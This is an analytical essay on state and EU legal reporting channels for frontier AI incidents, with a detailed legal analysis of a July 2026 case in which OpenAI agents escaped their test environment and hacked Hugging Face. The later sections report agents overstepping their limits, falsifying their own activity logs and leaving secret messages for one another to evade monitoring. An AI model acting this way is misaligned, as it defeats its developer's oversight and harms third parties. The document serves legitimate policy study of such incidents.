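# Legal Incident-Reporting Channels for Frontier AI and Whether They Can Carry Warnings of Accelerating AI Research

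## What is a legal reporting channel, and what would a warning about faster AI research contain?

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also use them in their own research to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this speeds up AI research, people inside the company will see it first, and almost everything they see is confidential. Suppose an engineer has an internal chart showing how much sooner projects now finish, and thinks a government ought to see it. Her contract probably forbids her to send it. She may not know which office would take it, whether that office would keep it secret, or whether she would lose her job. Her employer would also take a risk by sending the chart to a public authority, since it might then reach a rival.

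A legislature can settle these matters in advance with a statute that names the office, describes the information, says who must or may send it, and forbids reprisals. This creates a pre-authorized route, so the holder of the information need not decide case by case whether to break confidence. In aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) cites this arrangement as an example for AI. Legislatures have only recently built such routes for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and they had mainly accidents and dangerous behaviour in mind. Evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research and development (acceleration evidence) is different from both.

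### Duty, permission and protection

A reporting law can require people to report, allow them to report, or protect them after they report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) does all three, for different people.

Companies that are frontier developers must report any critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that harm has already occurred. If a large developer fails to report one, the state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The duty also helps a company that wants to report anyway, because it can tell its investors and partners that it had no choice.

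Permission to report is weaker than a duty to report. Cal OES must run a mechanism through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, but nobody has to use it. The agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The provision also doesn't release contractors from confidentiality agreements.

SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose certain dangers, barring a frontier developer from retaliating against them or enforcing a contract that forbids the disclosure. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk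 that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. No rule requires an employee who has such information to disclose it.

In California, developers and the public report to Cal OES, but the new protection for covered employees applies to disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not mention Cal OES, although the state's older whistleblower statute remains in force. Whether California lets insiders report therefore depends on who the insider is, which office they report to and what they report.

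In June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues distinguished mandated reporters from permitted ones and recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. They also noted that many existing whistleblower protections cover only violations of law, so an employee who exposes something risky but legal may have no protection, and they suggested that policymakers consider wider coverage. Speeding up AI research is legal, so an engineer who warned about it would usually not qualify for protections that require a violation.

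### Who holds the evidence, and what it looks like

The company has the most information, and since the secrets are largely its own, it can disclose them when it likes. An employee sees only part of that information and works under contract. Outside evaluators, who test models for a developer, often before release, work under terms the developer heavily influences, and Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how far those terms limit what evaluators can disclose. Auditors are in a similar position. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, gave auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, but let the developer restrict note-taking, require auditors to read on its premises and impose confidentiality. A state agency that has received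 a report needs its own legal authority before it can pass the report on.

Companies hold several kinds of evidence about faster AI research. One is the share of research that AI does, such as how much of the company's new code a model wrote or how many experiments it designed and ran without a person. Companies can measure this easily, but it is also easy to misread, because the work a model does in bulk may be the least important.

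Another is measured speed-up, meaning how much sooner a team reaches a result with AI than without it. The best way to measure it is to assign comparable tasks at random, some with AI and some without, and time them; researchers' own guesses of the time saved are much weaker evidence. An official who learns only the share of work done by AI cannot tell whether research has sped up modestly or dramatically. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does that part *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. Even an AI that did half the work instantly would only double the pace. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the work stays the same, so it leaves out AI that opens up research nobody would otherwise have tried.

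Evaluators also measure the length of the tasks that a model can complete unaided at a fixed rate of success, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for them. Outsiders can do this for any model they have access to, but they generally cannot test models that a company has not released. Results on unreleased models are a further kind of evidence, perhaps the most telling. They show how far the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. They also affect how to interpret the other evidence, since a measurement on a released model may describe a stage of research that the company has already passed. For share and speed-up, outsiders depend almost entirely on the company's own records.

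### Why tell a government early, and why not

The main argument for early notice is that if AI speeds up research, it shortens the time between a warning and the capability warned about, but doesn't speed up legislation or rulemaking. The California Legislature gave a related reason in SB 53, finding that timely incident reports let the government monitor and respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Bommasani and colleagues cite a warning in an international scientific report on AI safety that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities. The same report found significant uncertainty about how developers' internal use of AI could affect the rate of AI development. Developers hold much of the evidence that would reduce this uncertainty.

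Their comparison with the energy industry is similar. Oil companies did not fully share their research on climate impacts with policymakers, and governments decided later and with less knowledge than they might have had. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. I think the comparison supports access to evidence even if every developer is acting in good faith.

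One objection to reporting faster AI research is that a single company's speed-up figure would settle little, because experts disagree on whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the international report found partial evidence for all three. Over-inclusive reporting rules have also made useful reports hard to find in other fields, which is why Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms. A duty to report anything that hints at faster research would go against that advice. An agency that receives a warning also needs staff who can understand it and some power to act on it. These objections seem to be stronger reasons for choosing carefully what to report than for reporting nothing, since the experts disagree partly for lack of data.

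Secrecy is the harder problem. A rival that learns a company has automated much of its research will know that the approach works and can guess when the next model will arrive. Investors would pay for the same information, and so might a foreign intelligence service deciding whose model to steal. Bommasani and colleagues offer a sensible test: a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and can give more sensitive information to the government "at little risk" if the government keeps it secure. Most evidence of acceleration is sensitive, so reporting it safely depends almost entirely on the government's security. Voluntary disclosure does not solve the problem either, because companies can publish the figures that suit them and withhold the rest.

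### How the laws came about

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and would have created a state board to oversee them. Firms would also have had to be able to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether they operated in risky settings. He would accept only a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Evidence that AI research is accelerating is among the most direct evidence of that trajectory, and the veto left California without a channel for collecting it.

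Newsom enlisted outside experts the same day. Their work became the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which drew more than 60 submissions on its March 2025 draft and appeared in final form on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no bill. It did recommend public disclosure, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events, and the findings at the head of SB 53 refer to it with approval. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe a lighter law than SB 1047, and note that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passage. (Singer was a lead writer of the California Report.)

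New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and later signed an amendment that brought it close to California's law. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, which was signed on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same date as New York's and is the first in any state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

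The European Union legislated before any of them, with the AI Act of 2024. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026.

### Which companies the laws cover

All four laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models they cover. The three state laws add a revenue test for their heavier duties.

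| Law | In effect | Training compute | Revenue test | Reports go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 (engrossed bill) | Above $500 million (engrossed bill) | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General (engrossed bill) |
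| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | More than 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | The AI Office, a body within the European Commission |

SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its compute limit. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the limit, whether or not it releases the model. This matters for evidence of acceleration because a model that only the company's own researchers use can still count. New York's text likewise covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarizes the scope more narrowly, as covering developers that make their models available there.

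The revenue test combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates over the preceding calendar year. A company above the line is a large frontier developer and must send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. A company below the line must still report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Because the test is based on revenue, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would not have to send summaries, even if it put all its effort into automating AI research. The thresholds also exclude a firm that does such research with a rented model, since, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains of the New York law, companies that only use or build on others' models are not frontier developers.

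Bommasani and colleagues advised against using compute alone as a threshold, partly because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that more capable and riskier models could fall below 10^26 for that reason. Faster AI research would presumably bring such algorithms sooner, so the acceleration that a warning would describe could also move models out of the law's reach. For now I think this is a secondary worry, since the companies with the most evidence of acceleration are probably also among the biggest spenders on training. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

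The European threshold is ten times lower and less rigid. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the regulator can also consider a model's measured capabilities, training data and number of users, and that a scientific panel can alert the authorities to a model that may pose systemic risk even if it falls below every numerical limit.

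## Which incidents must AI developers report in California, New York and Illinois?

All three states use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of incident. Only one kind doesn't require actual harm, and it must meet several conditions at once. Two of the four are defined using the term "catastrophic risk".

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be both foreseeable and material. The company must contribute materially to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, and the harm must exceed 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of lost or damaged property. The California Legislature also required that all of it come from one incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

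- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes storage and use, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk without ever reaching a customer, even if a copy of its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) is only stored on a server.

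The single-incident condition may exclude large losses that add up from many smaller ones. Suppose a model runs 20,000 separate frauds of $100,000 each, totaling $2 billion. If each fraud is its own incident, none comes near the threshold. A state lawyer could argue that one model running one scheme is one incident, and since the Act doesn't define "incident", either reading could be right. Harm that builds up gradually across many models and companies almost certainly doesn't meet the condition.

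The human oversight condition applies only to the cyberattacks and crimes. If a criminal directs a model through a cyberattack step by step, that part of the definition does not apply, however large the damage, because a human supervised the work. The weapons part requires only that the model help, so it applies even when a human is in charge.

The Act excludes some risks from the definition. A developer need not count information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). It also need not count lawful activity of the federal government, or harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

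A fall in share prices does not count as property damage either. If news of an AI-run attack cut a bank's market value by $5 billion, none of that loss would count toward the $1 billion threshold. Destroyed data might count, because the Act defines property to include intangible property.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, lists these events:

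1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

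The harm requirement has some odd results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, SB 53 would require no incident report until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. The harm might come years later and in another country, where nobody could trace it back to the theft. If a model escaped its developer's control and deleted $300 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report that either. The loss is too small for the second category, and the third applies only if someone is injured, though an injury as minor as a broken wrist would be enough.

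SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider version of the first category, which also covers property damage and applies to foundation models generally. The wider version helps determine which employees count as covered employees, but it doesn't add to what a company must report.

It is not entirely clear how much harm an incident must cause to fall into the second category. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, interpret it as requiring 50 casualties or $1 billion. The legal text refers only to harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. If an attack that could have killed hundreds kills three people, the risk has arguably materialized. A company deciding whether to report would have an obvious reason to prefer the higher threshold.

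Arnold and Llerena object that if a law requires reports only after massive damage or loss of life, governments will learn little they don't already know. This seems right for the second category, since officials would hear of a billion-dollar cyberattack anyway. The objection is less convincing for the first and third categories, where one injury is enough to require a report. If a machine hurts a warehouse worker, outsiders may see an ordinary accident, and only the developer may know that a frontier model was out of control. The government would then learn something new from a report, though only after the injury.

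Legislators added much of the harm requirement late, as a concession to the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (11 September 2025), lists the changes made to meet their concerns. Legislators limited "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The latest amendments were published only the week before the analysis, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

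Pressure to widen the law again has grown since then. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that California still has to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents. Governor Newsom's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would expand incident reporting, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals, so the four categories in the law still apply.

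### Deception of the developer

The fourth category is the only one that requires no actual harm. To see how its conditions work, suppose a company has a model run experiments overnight while a separate program monitors the model's logs. The model downloads a file it was not allowed to have and writes false log entries so that the monitoring program misses the download.

The company must first decide whether the model used deceptive techniques. False entries probably qualify. If the model had instead found a route that nobody monitored, the company could argue that the model took the easiest path and hid nothing. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended.

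The deception must also be directed at the developer and serve to subvert controls or monitoring. A model that lies only to a customer does not meet the first condition. A model that falsely claims to have finished a task deceives its developer, but it may leave every control in place. In the invented case, the false entries defeated the monitoring program, and both conditions seem to be met.

Companies also build tests that try to get models to deceive, and the Act excludes what happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion would not normally cover a test of some other skill, such as hacking, even if the model cheated during the test. It does not cover the overnight experiments, because they were ordinary work.

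Finally, the company must ask whether the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It would have to connect some false log entries to a future event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena, discussing a real case, thought this condition was the hardest to satisfy. They note that autonomous hacking skill can make a model's actions more consequential, but so can most improvements in capability. The condition would therefore cover a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how strictly it is read.

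A company that reasonably answers "no" to any of these questions does not have to report under this category. It answers them in private, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand the logs and check. Arnold and Llerena think this order is backwards, because reporting is supposed to produce the information that is often needed to tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk. Their article responded to an incident that raised these questions in practice, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

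### How a developer files a report in California

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the Act doesn't define when an incident counts as discovered. The 15 days could start when an engineer first sees suspicious logs, or weeks later, when the company's lawyers conclude that the incident fits the definition.

If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES and, depending on the incident, could be a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether this notice replaces the 15-day report, so a careful company would send both.

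The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a model escapes control and is about to injure people for the first time, the third category does not yet apply because nobody has been hurt. SB 53 therefore sets no deadline for a warning unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident. Other laws might set one, and most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

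Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Large developers use the same portal for their internal-use summaries, which they must submit even when no incident has happened.

The Act specifies four items for an incident report:

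- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Members of the public would struggle with the second item. Someone outside the company could describe an injury, but to explain why a deception qualifies, they would need to know the developer's controls and how the model got around them. The first item, the date, also shows that the form is meant for discrete events such as accidents. A gradual change in how fast a company does research has no single date to report.

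The fourth item is the most relevant to AI research inside companies, but it depends on the term "internal use", which the Act doesn't define. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, suggested that the term may refer to updates or modifications to a model. The more natural reading includes any use of a model by the company that built it. Elsewhere, the Act requires large developers to describe how they review risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how they manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. Neither requirement would make much sense if internal use meant only modification.

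A developer can meet these requirements in a few sentences. SB 53 does not require the details that Arnold and Llerena say officials would want after a serious incident, including how well the company had secured the test environment, how long it took to detect the problem, whether it had seen similar incidents before and whether any harm was continuing. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to. The developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is exempt. A brief, accurate report that omits these details would therefore probably be lawful.

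Developers may also report incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold, which the Act encourages but does not require.

### Penalties

In California, a company that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties have no right to sue over noncompliance, so a person injured in an unreported incident could not use the Act to sue the company for failing to report it.

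The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, even for a group just above the $500 million revenue threshold. A developer that large would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit by the state than about the money.

The penalty clause also covers a large developer that fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the safety document that the Act requires it to publish. Each framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to tell Cal OES about near misses could face a penalty for breaking the promise, although the Act doesn't require such reports. Companies can therefore bind themselves to report more, but the risk of a penalty gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

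### New York and Illinois

The three states define "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena write and the enacted texts confirm. The thresholds, the forms of model conduct and the exclusions in the definition of catastrophic risk also match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
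|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from having facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
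| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The states differ most in when the reporting period starts. Suppose a company finds logs on 1 March that give it good reason to believe a critical safety incident has happened, and confirms the incident on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March. In California, it would be due by 16 March if the company "discovered" the incident when it found the logs, or by 4 April if discovery means confirmation.

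New York nearly adopted California's rule. Governor Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders won a 72-hour deadline in the December 2025 deal, and the amendment that brought most of the law into line with California's kept it. The 72-hour rule is now in the codified text, New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026).

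These rules speed up reporting but do not expand what must be reported. A company must reasonably believe that an incident meeting every condition of a critical safety incident has occurred. If it reasonably concludes that a deception did not demonstrate increased catastrophic risk, it does not have to report the deception to New York or California. The Illinois Act requires harm in three of its four categories and sets the property threshold at $1 billion, although Capitol News Illinois (2026) described a duty to report incidents that "could cause harm" and gave the threshold as $1 million.

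New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model released to the general public will almost always qualify. An unreleased model that only researchers in San Francisco have built and used may not, and a company could then report an incident involving it on California's slower timetable. The incident-reporting section of the Illinois Act does not require a model to have a connection to the state.

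New York's new office has more power than Cal OES to improve the reports it receives. The legislature authorized the office to make rules for carrying out the law and to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to ask for the details that Arnold and Llerena want. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES make regulations only to designate federal rules that may replace its own.

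Illinois's enacted law, Public Act 104-0538, sets the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. It sends reports directly to the Attorney General, the official who can sue. The state's reporting mechanism must include all four of California's items, but the sentence that sets out the developer's duty lists only the first three. A company could argue that it need not disclose the fourth, whether internal use was involved, although the form will presumably include that question.

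New York and Illinois also require each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement naming three contacts, one of whom must answer official inquiries about the law. A developer that doesn't file faces penalties of $1,000 a day. California's SB 53 requires no such filing, so Cal OES may have to work out which companies must report to it.

### When a federal rule can replace the state report

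All three laws let a developer follow a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. In California, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares to Cal OES that it intends to follow the designated rule complies with SB 53's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the rule stops qualifying.

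The federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California, so Cal OES could approve an arrangement under which it stops receiving incident reports from the companies that opt in. New York avoids this by requiring companies that opt in to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it.

California would still be able to punish a developer that opts in to the federal standard and then fails to meet it, because that failure violates SB 53. This applies even if the federal document is only guidance and isn't binding under federal law.

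Unlike California and New York, Illinois accepts the federal rule only if it also requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A developer that follows the rule complies with the whole Illinois Act, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. In California and New York, the substitution covers only incident reporting.

Even without a designation, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence agency's contract forbade a company to disclose an incident involving a model built for the agency, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident to Cal OES.

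## Did the Hugging Face break-in have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without human instruction. The agents ran on two or more OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased. SB 53 had been in force for just over six months. It was the only one of the three state laws that could have required a report, because New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027. Whether it did is less certain than state officials and some of the press have suggested.

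### When a report would have been due

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, which fits the roughly two and a half days given in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July, according to both Arnold and Llerena and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The two dates are easy to confuse because OpenAI disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model on 20 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

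If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline was 4 August. The state might argue for an earlier date. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and the Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI could not have discovered the July attack before it happened, but an earlier escape might count as a separate incident with its own deadline. These deadlines apply only if the events fit one of the four categories of critical safety incident.

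### Three categories that require harm

The first category covers access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The agents broke into another company's systems, which is not the same as stealing OpenAI's weights. The state does allege that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company on another occasion. Even if that access had extended to the weights, the law would require an injury, and Arnold and Llerena found none in the Hugging Face case.

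The second category requires a catastrophic risk to materialize. The agents' conduct fits the definition well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the amount of harm does not fit, as Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, far from $1 billion. On the looser reading, any harm is enough once the risk has materialized, but the state would still have to show that this attack carried a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or of damage on the scale of $1 billion. Many other organizations use the models and data that Hugging Face hosts, so an attack there could in principle spread to them. That possibility alone is probably not enough to create a duty to report.

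The third category is loss of control. What happened in July fits the ordinary meaning of that term, and falls outside the category only because the loss of control must cause death or bodily injury. If the same attack had injured a patient by disrupting a service they depended on, OpenAI would have had to report it.

### The deception category

The remaining category, a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, does not require an injury. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But they might have used every available means to complete the task without concealing anything.

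Stronger evidence came in late August from METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI had given limited access to investigate. According to Mission Local's account of their findings, agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers monitor agents largely through such logs, so faking them seems to meet both requirements, that the techniques be deceptive and that they subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI might answer that the agents faked the entries for some other purpose, such as passing the test, and that any effect on monitoring was incidental. SB 53 does not explain how to establish an AI agent's purpose.

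The break-in might have had to be reported even though the agents were taking part in an evaluation. The law excludes evaluations only in its deception category, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. If an agent escaped control during a safety test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it. KQED was therefore mistaken in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, as was Mission Local in describing the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

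The exclusion probably does not cover OpenAI's test either. OpenAI's researchers were measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that the researchers had designed the test to bring out deception of OpenAI, or had even contemplated an attack on a real company. In an April 2026 episode that KQED also describes, a researcher dared an early Mythos model, built by Anthropic, to escape its sealed-off environment and send word once it was out. A developer would have a much better claim to the exclusion there, at least for conduct the researcher had asked for, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's agents to escape.

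The last condition is that the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet. They note that the incident caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, and they see only a remote connection between it and a future incident that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property.

Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The condition concerns what the deception demonstrates about risk, and an incident that causes only a small loss, as this one did in July, can still demonstrate a serious risk. Hundreds of agents acted together for more than two days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls if safeguards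 are inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

However, SB 53 requires that the risk has increased without giving a baseline. The risk had clearly gone up compared with what people outside OpenAI believed in June, but the increase was smaller compared with what OpenAI already knew about its models' hacking skills. The missing filters also make this test weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, though they matter less to the risk from internal testing, where developers remove such filters on purpose.

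It therefore remains unclear whether the break-in had to be reported, as Arnold and Llerena found, but the falsified logs have since made the deception much easier to establish. The answer now depends mainly on whether there was increased catastrophic risk, and a lawyer could argue either side in good faith.

### What state officials concluded

Cal OES took a firmer view. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the agency's Homeland Security Division, testified at a state privacy and consumer protection hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local reported his testimony but did not describe how he applied the individual conditions.

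Snow testified about two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings. If the public record was his only source, he could not have considered the falsified logs. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but does not explain why this incident fell outside the law.

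Snow's testimony does not bind a court or the Attorney General, who could still sue. But it would help a company justify not reporting the next incident, because its lawyers can point out that the agency that receives the reports publicly declined to treat an autonomous attack on another company as reportable.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the same hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Cal OES receives no reports, that could mean no reportable incidents have occurred or companies are not reporting them, and SB 53 gives the agency no way to find out which.

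State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. In July he told KQED he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because it had several triggers. He has an interest in defending the bill he lost, and nobody can test the claim. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

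### How the facts came out

The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. The company had recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and could tell that an autonomous agent was behind them, but its post of 16 July did not identify OpenAI. A less capable or less candid victim might have missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it.

OpenAI then supplied the missing fact voluntarily. According to KQED, the company told Bloomberg that it had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones. A spokesperson later promised that OpenAI would give the relevant authorities a technical report and publish its findings, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Governments received information, but OpenAI chose which governments to tell, when and how much.

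An SB 53 report might not have added much, because the law requires little information and OpenAI had already published most of it. The report would also have gone to Cal OES rather than to the public. Its main value would have been the explanation of why the incident qualified, which would have committed OpenAI to a position on deception and catastrophic risk.

METR and Redwood Research added far more detail. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board the agents used to communicate, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of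 the policy group Encode AI, praised their report but said that it left open what OpenAI knew and when. A regulator would most want independent answers to these questions, but the company under investigation was able to exclude them.

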